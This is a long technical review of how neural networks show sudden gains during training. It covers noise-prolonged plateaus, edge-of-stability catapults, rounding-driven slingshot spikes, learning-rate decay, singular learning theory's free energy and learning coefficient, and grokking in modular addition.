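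Noise also moves networks between solutions in ordinary training. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits and switched off the noise at different points by computing the gradient on all the data at once. Each network then settled into the nearest solution. When they switched off the noise early in training, the solution depended on the timing, which suggests that the weights were still moving between separate regions. When they switched it off later, the networks always settled into similar solutions. More noise prolonged the early phase and led to solutions where the loss surface was flatter, but test accuracy varied only weakly, and the researchers don't report any sudden gain from noise.

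### A plateau that noise prolongs

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) tested the effect of noise on a task with a deliberate ambiguity. Each input contains a six-character string that goes with *K* different four-character targets, and a two-character selector that determines which target is correct. If *K* is 20, a network that ignores the selector can only narrow the answer down to 20 candidates, so its lowest possible loss is log 20, or about 3.0. A network that uses the selector can reach zero. The "marginal" in the title is the prediction from the string alone, and the "conditional" is the prediction that also uses the selector.

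The loss of a small four-layer transformer reached log *K* within a few hundred steps. It stayed there, often for thousands of steps, and then fell almost to zero. The plateau matched log *K* to within a few per cent for *K* from 3 to 36.

The length of the plateau depended on the total number of examples, *D*, which is the number of strings times *K*. Sahasrabudhe defines the waiting time as the number of steps until the loss falls below half of log *K*. With 10,000 examples, the waiting time was about 1,600 steps whether *K* was 5, 10, 20 or 36, and with 20,000 examples it was about 3,950. As *D* rose from 3,000 to 36,000, the waiting time grew from 450 to 8,750 steps, roughly in proportion to *D*^1.19. Most of this growth occurred because a larger dataset takes more steps to go through. With 128 examples per step, the network had seen each example about 19 times by the end of the shortest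 waiting time and 31 times by the end of the longest.

The network learned most strings during the same period rather than one at a time. At half the waiting time, it had reached 80% accuracy on none of 200 sampled strings for either *K* = 10 or *K* = 20. At one and a half times the waiting time, it had reached that accuracy on 99% of them for *K* = 10 and 87% for *K* = 20. This suggests that it was developing a shared method of using the selector. The change was not very abrupt, however. For *K* = 10, the share of strings above 80% accuracy rose from under 5% to over 80% between steps 1,400 and 2,400. That rise took about 70% as long as the period before it.

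The network also made hidden progress. Sahasrabudhe regularly swapped the selectors between examples to check whether the loss rose, which would mean that the network was using them. On average, the swap began to raise the loss about halfway through the waiting time. One attention head in the first layer seemed especially important, because removing it in the middle of the transition raised the loss more than removing any other head.

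More noise made the wait longer, contrary to the barrier-crossing prediction. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 increased the waiting time from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. At 0.005, the network didn't learn to use the selector at all.

Smaller batches, which also add noise, increased the number of steps from 1,000 with 512 examples per batch to 23,200 with 32. But the number of examples processed is a fairer measure, and it varied much less:

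| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

The network needed roughly the same number of examples at batch sizes from 64 to 512, despite the differences in gradient noise, as it would if it were slowly accumulating a weak signal. Only the smallest batch size departed from this pattern. The barrier-crossing explanation predicts that smaller batches need fewer steps, but they needed many more.

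The shape of the loss surface is another reason to doubt that there was a barrier. Sahasrabudhe measured its curvature in the directions where it was highest and lowest. For *K* = 20, typical values on the plateau were 2.8 and −0.005. The negative value means that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, so the plateau was a saddle rather than a local minimum. The curvature became positive in every direction only after the network had learned the task.

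The way down was so shallow that, with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, a displacement along it would take about 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of *e*. The run used AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), which rescales the steps, and it left the plateau much sooner. During the plateau, successive weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of about 0.04. At the transition, the cosine rose to about 0.8. However, the measurements don't show that the weights left the plateau along the direction of negative curvature. Large networks have many slightly downward-curving directions, and most of them may be unrelated to the selector.

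### How noise can hold a network in place

Sahasrabudhe proposes that an entropic force kept the network on the plateau. Such a force comes from the noise itself, and Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain it with a loss of the form

*V* = *g*(*y*)*x*²/2.

The loss is zero at *x* = 0 for every value of *y*. But noise keeps pushing *x* away from zero, which raises the loss more where *g* is large and the sides are steep. On average, this creates a force along *y* proportional to −*T g*′(*y*)/*g*(*y*), where *T* is the noise strength. The force pushes *y* towards values where the sides are less steep.

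Di Carlo and colleagues measured this effect in image classifiers. They found paths of low loss between separately trained networks and showed that curvature was higher in the middle of the paths than at the ends. They then placed a network partway along a path and trained it while restricting it to the path. It drifted back to an end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way, and drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. Entropic forces therefore act on trained networks, at least under this restriction. Without it, the networks left the path.

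Applying this to Sahasrabudhe's plateau requires a further assumption, that the gradients for the *K* possible targets mostly cancel while the network ignores the selector, so the noise has little effect. If the network started to use the selector, the gradients would stop cancelling and the noise would push the weights back. That would explain why a higher learning rate lengthens the plateau, but Sahasrabudhe didn't measure this force directly.

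Some of the delay has simpler explanations. Adam divides its steps by the size of recent gradients, so if most of the gradient is already noise, adding more shrinks the useful part of each step. Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, and so slow learning without any entropic force. This doesn't explain the effect of the learning rate, because a higher rate enlarges the useful part of the step too. But a high learning rate can also make steps too large for the steepest directions, even without noise. Sahasrabudhe suggests adding noise to the gradient while keeping the learning rate fixed, which would help to separate the effects of noise from those of step size.

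Most of the results also come from a single random seed. Where Sahasrabudhe used three, the standard deviation of the waiting time was between 22% and 71% of its mean. The paper also gives waits of 3,200 and 3,950 steps for what seem to be the same settings, so small differences between conditions mean little. The three-seed averages below don't rise steadily with the learning rate, but they are all longer than the single-seed wait at 0.001:

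| Examples | Wait at 0.001, one seed | Average wait at higher learning rates, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 800 | 2,850 at 0.005; 3,250 at 0.007; 2,183 at 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1,850 | 5,950 at 0.003; 9,867 at 0.005; 8,533 at 0.007 |
| 20,000 | 3,950 | 5,750 at 0.002; 30,300 at 0.003 |

The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but the figure of 3.6 is uncertain. The paper's introduction lists seven falsified candidate mechanisms, but its appendix lists six as falsified and one as inconclusive. One of the six is that incorrect labels help the network leave the plateau. Incorrect labels made the plateau sixteen times as long, but the appendix acknowledges that they also made the task harder. The case against barrier crossing is more convincing, because the results for learning rate, batch size and curvature all count against it. These results don't rule out barriers in other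 tasks, but they do mean that random-looking movement on a plateau is not evidence that noise will end it.

### Steps too large for the curvature

A high learning rate can destabilise training even if the gradient is exact. Suppose the loss along one direction is *λq*²/2, where *q* is the distance from the bottom and *λ* is the curvature. With learning rate *η*, each step of gradient descent multiplies *q* by 1 − *ηλ*, so the distance shrinks only if *λ* is below 2/*η*.

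With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies *q* by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies *q* by −1.5, so the weight bounces from side to side, further out each time.

Neural networks often train right at this limit. Farid describes work by Cohen and colleagues, who trained networks with gradients computed on the full dataset. The highest curvature rose until it reached 2/*η* and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling, though unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability. In Farid's own experiment, a one-layer transformer trained successfully in 144 of 168 runs. Its final curvature was typically 7% above the limit, across learning rates that spanned a factor of about 100.

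These networks don't diverge, because the curvature changes as the weights move. As the bouncing grows, it moves the weights towards places where the surface is less curved, which reduces the bouncing. The loss usually jitters but falls overall, so operating at the edge of stability doesn't by itself produce a sudden gain.

A loss spike can occur if training starts where the curvature is well above the limit. Farid illustrates this with the two-weight model, using the loss (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)²/2. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives zero loss, and these pairs form a curve. The curvature across it is *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 where both weights equal 1 and higher where they are unequal. Training starts near *w*₁ = 1.6 and *w*₂ = 0.4, where the curvature is about 2.7, above the limit of 2.11 for a learning rate of 0.95.

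The first steps overshoot, and the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps. The overshooting also makes the weights more equal, which lowers the curvature. Once the curvature falls below the limit, the weights settle at a point where it is 2.01. Lewkowycz and colleagues, who introduced this model, call the process a catapult. At an even higher learning rate, training diverges.

The loss falls suddenly after the spike, but the network in this example gains no new ability from the fall. It had almost solved the task before the spike, and it ends with a different solution that fits equally well. In a real network, a catapult could in principle lead to a solution that works better on unseen data. Farid considers the cause of the spikes in large pretraining runs an open question. None of the capability jumps in the previous sections has been traced to a catapult.

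### Slingshots and rounding errors

Slingshots, which are loss spikes that recur after a network has fitted its training data, are better candidates. Thilak and colleagues discovered them while studying grokking and found that they coincided with jumps in test accuracy. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pattern on modular division, where each spike came with a step up in test accuracy.

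They traced the spikes to rounding. Late in training, the network gives the correct answer a probability that differs from 1 by less than about one ten-millionth. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this difference to zero, so the gradient for the correct answer disappears, while the small gradients for the wrong answers remain. This imbalance makes the average weights of the final layer drift, which makes the network's internal features drift too, and each drift strengthens the other.

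Meanwhile, Adam magnifies the tiny gradients. Eventually the drift makes the network less confident about some examples, and the gradient for their correct answers suddenly returns. Adam then takes a step typically about 50 times larger than those of the previous pass through the data, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing. When Liu and colleagues switched only the loss computation to 64-bit arithmetic, the spikes disappeared. The drift grows by reinforcing itself during training, so it fits the broad reading of amplification, although it amplifies an error.

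Whether the spikes cause the gains is a separate matter. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the loss calculation to avoid the rounding and compared the two versions:

| Task | Standard calculation | Corrected calculation |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* modulo 31, with weight decay | repeated spikes, 94% test accuracy | no spikes, 100%, and faster in all five runs |
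| *a*² + *b*² modulo 97, without weight decay | one spike, which cut test accuracy from 61% to 23% | no spike, smooth rise to 85% |

In these tasks, the spikes slowed learning or undid it, and the network generalised better without them. Barron and colleagues suggest that spikes can seem to help when a network rescales its internal vectors just before the output and nothing limits the size of its weights. A spike then makes the weights larger, so later steps change them by a smaller proportion, much as a lower learning rate would.

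This account may explain the steps in accuracy that Thilak and colleagues saw, but the two tasks in the table don't test it. Slingshots are therefore the closest thing to a capability gain caused by optimiser instability, though such gains can also occur without it.

### Lowering the learning rate

Some sudden drops in loss happen because developers changed a training setting. Many developers keep the learning rate high for most of a run and lower it near the end. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss improves much faster as soon as the learning rate starts to fall. With the older cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout the run, improvement slows towards the end.

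The usual explanation is the river-valley landscape, which Wen and colleagues developed for language models. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gently sloping path of low loss (the river) between steep sides. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly downstream but keeps them bouncing high up on the sides. Lowering the rate lets them sink to the river, and the loss falls to reflect the progress they had made downstream.

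Their simplest example is the loss *γx*₁²/2 − *x*₂. The river is the line *x*₁ = 0, and progress means increasing *x*₂. Suppose *γ* is 10 and each gradient in the *x*₁ direction has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.1 per step along the river, while the bouncing adds 5 to it on average. If the learning rate drops to 0.01, the bouncing soon adds only about 0.26. Over the 15 steps after the drop, the loss falls by about 4.7 on average, compared with 1.5 if the rate had stayed at 0.1, even though progress along the river is ten times slower.

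Some direct evidence supports this picture. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) plots the loss around the weights as the learning rate falls and finds a valley of the expected shape. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) finds similar valleys in models other than transformer language models. It also reports that the highest curvature rises as the learning rate falls. This fits the limit of 2/*η*, because smaller steps can remain stable at higher curvature.

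"Valley" means something different here than in valley-finding and amplification. There, the valley is a direction of falling loss that training has to find, and movement along it makes further movement faster. In the river-valley picture, the weights are already in the valley when the learning rate drops. The loss falls because the bouncing dies down, a process that slows over time and involves no feedback between parts of the network. Evidence for a river-valley landscape is therefore not evidence for valley-finding and amplification.

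A drop in the average loss also needn't mean a new capability. To test whether an ability appeared suddenly or was hidden by the high learning rate, researchers could take checkpoints from well before the drop and briefly train each one at a low rate. If the resulting scores rise gradually from checkpoint to checkpoint, the ability developed gradually and lowering the rate revealed it. If they jump, the network itself changed suddenly. Lowering the rate might also end a plateau like Sahasrabudhe's, where a high rate stopped the network from learning to use the selector. The lower rate would then help create the ability, and checkpoints from early in the plateau would need longer training at that rate before they showed it.

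### Changing the data

A change in the training data can also cause a jump. If a network learns a skill at a rate proportional to the share of training examples that use it, raising that share from 0.5% to 20% makes learning 40 times faster from that step on. The score can then turn sharply upwards without a saddle, a barrier or any feedback. If developers change the data and lower the learning rate at the same time, the curve alone can't show which change caused the jump. Finding out requires two more runs from the same checkpoint, one with only the new data and one with only the lower learning rate.

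## Phase transitions in the statistical sense

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models such as neural networks, predicts when Bayesian phase transitions happen. Its relevance to sudden capability gains depends on whether training follows these transitions.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

A Bayesian starts with a prior probability density *φ*(*w*) for every setting *w* of the weights. After *n* examples, the posterior density is proportional to e^(−*nL*(*w*))*φ*(*w*), where *L*(*w*) is the average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an example. The free energy of a region is

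*F* = −log ∫ e^(−*nL*(*w*)) *φ*(*w*) d*w*,

with the integral taken over that region. The lower the free energy, the more posterior probability the region holds. If one region's free energy is 3 lower than another's, it is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

The free energy depends on how many settings in the region fit well, and not only on the best one. Take all the settings whose loss is within *ε* of the region's best. As *ε* shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ*, and the exponent *λ* is the learning coefficient. With *n* examples, the data barely distinguish between settings whose average losses differ by less than 1/*n*. The region's weight is therefore about e^(−*nL*) for the quality of its best point, times a volume of about *n*^(−*λ*). Taking the negative logarithm gives the approximation

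*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*.

A solution is degenerate if the weights can move in some directions with little or no effect on the loss, and more degenerate solutions have a lower *λ*. In simple cases, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to *λ*, a direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a flat direction adds nothing. In the two-weight model, every pair of weights with the right product has zero loss, so one direction is flat and *λ* is 1/2 instead of 1. *λ* varies between solutions in a neural network, but in a model with *d* parameters and no degeneracy it is *d*/2 at every solution, so it doesn't affect which one is favoured.

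Suppose that a second solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the first and a *λ* that is 5 higher. The two are equally probable when

0.01*n* = 5 log *n*,

which happens at about *n* = 4,170. If these are the only two solutions and other terms are negligible, the posterior divides between them as follows:

| Examples | Free energy of the first minus that of the second | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|
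| 1,000 | −24.5 | 0.000000002% |
| 3,000 | −10.0 | 0.004% |
| 4,000 | −1.5 | 19% |
| 4,500 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 7.4 | 99.9% |

The second solution's share rises from 10% to 90% between about 3,920 and 4,420 examples, an interval about an eighth as long as the first 3,920 examples. A training curve with this shape would show a sudden gain.

The share *p* also grows according to an equation much like the one for the two-weight model:

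d*p*/d*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(0.01 − 5/*n*).

For large *n* the last factor is nearly constant and the curve is S-shaped, even though no weight's growth speeds up another's. The evidence for the second solution builds up at an almost steady rate, and converting that evidence into a probability produces the S-shape. An S-curve that fits the equation for amplification is therefore not enough to show that amplification caused it.

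### Examples and training steps

The theory has no variable for training time, because *n* counts examples. Its proponents treat the connection between *n* and training time as an open problem. One suggestion is that the gap is small for modern language models, which see most of their training text only once, so the number of examples grows with every step.

Even if every training step brings new data, the network after *n* examples is one point on a path from its initial weights, not a random draw from the posterior for *n* examples. In the two-weight model, the loss is exact, as if the network had unlimited data, so the posterior would already favour the correct product. Gradient descent still spends a long time on the plateau, so a shortage of data can't explain the delay.

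### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied syntax in BERT) compared the two kinds of transition in a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from them. Each example contains only one feature. The weights for each feature can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and at many of the points where the gradient is zero, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon means that the network represents five features and ignores the sixth, and a hexagon means that it represents all six.

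The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a *λ* of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a *λ* of 8.5. *λ* differs by 1.5 because three parameters are free in the pentagon but fixed in the hexagon: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias (a constant added to the output).

If constant terms are ignored, the hexagon should overtake the pentagon at about 445 examples. But the hexagon needs larger weights, which the prior penalises, and including that penalty moves the predicted crossover to 601. Chen and colleagues then sampled from the posterior at different dataset sizes, using ten datasets of each size. The samples changed from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the free energy formula can work with a moderate amount of data, although constant terms can matter a lot.

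They also trained the network by gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, starting near a four-sided solution to make transitions easier to observe. The loss plateaued at the polygons they had catalogued, and each drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated *λ*. In some runs the network went from a four-sided solution to a pentagon.

The number of examples, and therefore the posterior, stayed fixed during these runs, so a Bayesian transition at some smaller *n* can't have set off the drops. The posterior also didn't determine where training ended up. By the formula, the hexagon is more than a thousand times as probable as the pentagon at 1,000 examples, but no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some networks instead went from the pentagon to a variant that outputs a constant guess for the missing feature. This variant has the same *λ* as the hexagon but a higher loss.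 Even allowing for the hexagon's larger weights, the hexagon is more probable than the variant by the formula from about 200 examples upwards.

Chen and colleagues say that Bayesian transitions and transitions in training need not be related, since a barrier or a long distance may keep gradient descent from making a change that occurs in the posterior. They hypothesize that a Bayesian transition underlies each transition seen in training (the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis). Six of the eight transitions they observed supported this hypothesis, and the other two were inconclusive.

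The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because whenever a new solution has a lower loss and a higher *λ*, the formula without constant terms gives a crossover at some *n*. The hypothesis therefore largely amounts to the claim that networks become more complex as their loss falls, which saddle-to-saddle theory also predicts for linear networks.

A more demanding prediction is that, if the posterior goes through the transitions in the same order as training, each transition should reduce the loss by less per unit of added *λ* than the one before. The change to a pentagon reduced it by about 0.018 per unit, and the change to the variant with a constant guess by about 0.005. These values fit the prediction, although the estimates of *λ* for the most degenerate solutions were unreliable and sometimes negative.

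### Developmental stages in transformers

For larger networks, nobody has a list of solutions to compare. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead estimated *λ* at many checkpoints in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Their method starts from a checkpoint's weights and repeatedly makes small random changes to them, while also pulling them towards low loss and back towards the starting point. If the loss rises only a little on average, many nearby weight settings also have low loss, and *λ* is low.

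Strictly, *λ* is defined only at a local minimum, and a network mid-training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the estimates are still meaningful because they are stable when the pull towards the starting point is strong enough. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of *λ* briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

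One of their networks was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The changes in loss and *λ* below come from the first version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in *λ* | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | which token tends to follow the current one |
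| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common short phrases and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | attention to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | induction heads and better use of context |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | no major change found |

The stages match real changes inside the network, but most of them are not sudden capability gains. The second stage lasted about six times as long as the first. The fourth, when the model became much better at using its context, lasted as long as all the training before it.

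The third stage is the most unusual, because the network became simpler by this measure while the loss changed little. The change in loss was small mainly because the stage was short, less than a third as long as the training before it. Per step, the loss fell about twice as fast as in the fourth stage. The attention to the previous token that developed during the third stage became useful for induction only later, so this stage looks more like hidden progress than a capability gain. The drop of 1.6 in *λ* is also only about 3% of what it had gained by then, so it would be risky to draw strong conclusions from the drop alone.

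*λ* fell much more in a second network, which learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It acquired this ability between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Over the next 280,000 steps, *λ* fell in two stages, while many weights in the layer that rescales the final internal vector went to zero. Performance on typical inputs kept improving, but the network became worse at using its context when the inputs were unusually large, so these stages were not straightforwardly gains. They were not sudden either, since they lasted seven times as long as all the training before them.

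The free energy formula allows for such stages, since a lower *λ* at the same loss lowers the free energy. Proponents say they predicted these stages from the formula before finding them. But the formula doesn't explain when they occur during training, and Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account an open problem. They also say they haven't established a causal link between degeneracy and the changes in the network.

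### Do the stages need their own explanation?

In online discussions of singular learning theory, critics have argued that multi-component learning already explains these results. They see the stages as S-curves produced by parts that depend on one another, as when a network can't learn common phrases until it can use position. They also argue that this explanation gives more precise predictions than a measure of degeneracy does.

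Defenders reply that few people who weren't already using the theory expected training to divide into discrete stages. They also value the method because it needs no prior knowledge of the network's circuits. A researcher has to know what an induction head is to measure its growth, but *λ* can show that something has changed before anyone knows what to look for. It may do so even when the loss shows nothing unusual.

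The critics seem right about the S-curves. Hoogland and colleagues themselves found that the heads of the future induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed it. Multi-component learning predicts this. But when Singh and colleagues supplied perfect attention to the previous token in their clamping experiments, the plateau barely changed, so one part doesn't simply wait for another.

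Researchers also disagree about how discrete the stages are. One critic estimates that every known transition takes up more than about 5% of a logarithmic training axis. On an axis from step 1 to step 100,000, a transition that starts at step 10,000 and takes up 5% of the width lasts about 7,800 steps, more than three quarters as long as the training before it. The same critic expects large models to learn important behaviours through many small, overlapping changes, which a single measure for the whole network would blur together. Defenders hope to separate these changes by measuring *λ* for parts of the network or for particular kinds of data.

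The falls in *λ* are the best evidence that the stages are a further finding. Multi-component learning explains why a skill improves suddenly once its parts work together, but not why a network should simplify afterwards. The theory of degeneracy provides a way to measure that simplification but does not yet fully explain it either. The defenders therefore have a better case for *λ* as a measure than as a rival explanation of sudden gains.

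### Changing the penalty on large weights

The amount of data is only one quantity that can cause a statistical phase transition. Another is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which has the same effect as a prior that favours small ones. The product models show two kinds of response. With target 1 and penalty strength *β*, the loss for two weights is

(1 − *ab*)²/2 + *β*(*a*² + *b*²).

As *β* rises, the best value of the product falls as 1 − 2*β* and reaches zero at *β* = 0.5. Physicists call this a second-order transition because the solution changes continuously but its rate of change jumps.

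With three weights, the best product falls smoothly to 0.5 as *β* rises to about 0.198. At that point, a network with all its weights at zero does equally well, and beyond it the zero network does better, so the best product jumps from 0.5 to zero. This is a first-order transition, a term that some accounts of grokking also use.

Gradient descent makes the jump at a different point. If *β* rises slowly and the network trains to convergence each time, it stays near its old solution until *β* ≈ 0.236. At that point the product has fallen to 0.25, the local minimum disappears, and the network moves to zero. If *β* then falls again, the network stays at zero, which remains a local minimum for any positive *β*. Unlike the best solution, the one the network reaches depends on its history as well as on *β*.

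Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, found jumps of this kind in a network with two hidden layers that classified handwritten digits. They raised the penalty in small steps and retrained the network to convergence at each one. The error had five main jumps, and at each one the network became unable to recognise particular digits. Three networks with different trained weights followed almost identical curves and jumped at the same distances from zero in weight space.

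Ersoy and colleagues attribute the jumps to concave stretches of the error surface, where it curves downwards. The penalty can create a minimum on each side of such a stretch, with a saddle between them. Near one of the jumps, they found negative curvature in at least one direction, as this explanation requires.

The results connect a saddle to the loss of a specific ability, but the horizontal axis is the strength of the penalty. Each point represents a network after training had converged, so the jumps don't show how quickly a network learns a digit. Ersoy and Wiesner's later barrier-crossing experiment did follow a jump during training. The penalty determined which solution was better, but the weights needed noise to reach it.

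### Transitions that depend on many parts

In physics, a phase transition such as freezing is a collective effect of very many particles. A similar collective effect might occur in a wide network. This would differ from moving between saddles, where one unit or pattern becomes active at a time.

A transition can be sharp because a system has many parts. Suppose a network has *N* parts that must all share one of two states, and the free energies of the states differ by *δ* per part. The total difference is *Nδ*, so the probability of the second state goes from 10% to 90% as *δ* changes by 4.4/*N*. That interval is 0.44 with 10 parts and 0.00044 with 10,000. The sharpness comes from adding up small differences across the parts, so no part has to grow exponentially over time.

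A direct test would be to train networks of increasing width and measure how sharply their final solutions change with the amount of data or the penalty. A collective transition should become sharper as networks get wider, but there is no general reason to expect this if a single unit or pattern causes the change.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose studying networks with renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser resolution. They expect that different features may become important at different resolutions, and that some of these changes may be sharp, like a phase transition. But they point out that these changes need not be phase transitions, and that neural networks may lack the mathematical structure that makes these methods so powerful in physics. A sharp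 change across resolutions is also different from a sudden change during training. Their proposal offers a way to look for collective transitions, but showing that one causes a sudden capability gain would take further evidence.

### Which solution wins and how training gets there

Singular learning theory is best understood as describing which solution the data favour. It doesn't provide another mechanism for sudden gains during training, alongside escaping a saddle or crossing a barrier. Given the same statistical preference, training could move to the favoured solution quickly, after a long delay or never, depending on the loss landscape between the two solutions.

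Even if noisy gradient descent sampled the posterior perfectly in the long run, the difference in free energy between two regions would determine only how much time the weights eventually spend in each. The wait before the first crossing would depend on the barrier between them, so two landscapes with the same free energies could have waits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

The theory may still help explain why training ends with one solution rather than another. Researchers could test this by training the polygon network from many random starts on datasets of different sizes, and checking whether the most common final polygon changes near the predicted crossovers. If it does, the free energy predicts the outcome. If most networks still stop at a pentagon when the theory gives the hexagon a far higher probability, the path taken during training matters more than the free energy.

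## Delayed generalisation, or grokking

In grokking, performance on held-out examples jumps when the training loss is already low. The plateau before the jump is in the test loss (the loss on held-out examples), which is not used to compute the gradient, so something else must move the model from one way of fitting the training data to another.

Power and colleagues discovered grokking in two-layer transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) note in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the delay before these models generalised grew faster than exponentially as the training set shrank.

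### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these quickly, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 updates. Every update used the whole training set, so noise from sampling batches can't have caused the jump.

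The researchers worked out the algorithm from the trained weights. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle, so adding numbers becomes adding angles, and going past the full circle takes care of the remainder. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then does the following:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*.
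2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together. They use the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output layer computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is correct.

The network does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. With five frequencies of equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

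Nanda and colleagues tested this description by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The algorithm therefore accounts for the network's success, and the network's remaining computations made its performance slightly worse.

### Growth, then cleanup

Because the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints, using two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the rest on the training data, so it is low when the network can do well by memorising.

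| Updates | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually replaces memorised answers with the general algorithm, but this progress is hidden because neither training nor test loss reflects it. The sum of the squared weights falls during this phase, and falls faster during cleanup, when weight decay removes most of the memorising solution.

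Cleanup has such a large effect because, on input pairs the network never trained on, the memorising weights may support a wrong answer while the general circuit supports the correct one. For example, the general circuit might add 8 to the correct answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability), while the memorising weights add 10 to a wrong answer's. If there are no other serious candidates, the correct answer gets a probability of 12%. If weight decay then cuts the 10 to 5, that probability rises to 95%, even though the general circuit hasn't changed.

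Cleanup explains only part of the jump, because the restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup. The general circuit is still improving, and the embedding and output weights quickly concentrate on a few frequencies. The experiment shows that much of the circuit forms before the test loss drops, and that the remaining parts of the memorising solution hide the circuit's effect on that loss.

The jump is also less abrupt than it usually looks in plots of grokking. Cleanup took 4,600 updates, about half as many as all the training before it, although most of the improvement may have come in a shorter stretch. The researchers couldn't have used the two measures to anticipate the jump, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which they found in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

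### Which circuit costs less

In Nanda and colleagues' transformers, grokking took much longer with less weight decay and didn't happen without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler weights). Varma and colleagues explain this by comparing the efficiency of the memorising and general circuits, where a more efficient circuit produces equally large logits with smaller weights. Their explanation requires the general circuit to be more efficient but slower to learn.

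The memorising circuit develops first and fits the training data. Weight decay penalises it more than the general circuit for fitting the data equally well, so the total loss can fall further if the general circuit gradually replaces it.

The loss function helps to explain why the replacement is slow. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct answer's logit is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that answer. At the start of training, *p* is about 1/113, so 1 − *p* is close to 1. If the memorising circuit raises *p* to 99.9%, the gradient strengthening the general circuit becomes about a thousand times weaker. Weight decay stops the memorising circuit from reducing the error to zero, so some gradient remains to strengthen the general circuit.

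The efficiency account also implies that grokking should depend on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit needs extra weights to handle each additional example, but a general rule doesn't. Suppose that, to reach a certain level of confidence, the general circuit needs 100 units of squared weight and the memorising circuit needs 0.05 units per example. The two are then equally efficient at 2,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size. Below it, memorising needs less squared weight, so the network shouldn't grok.

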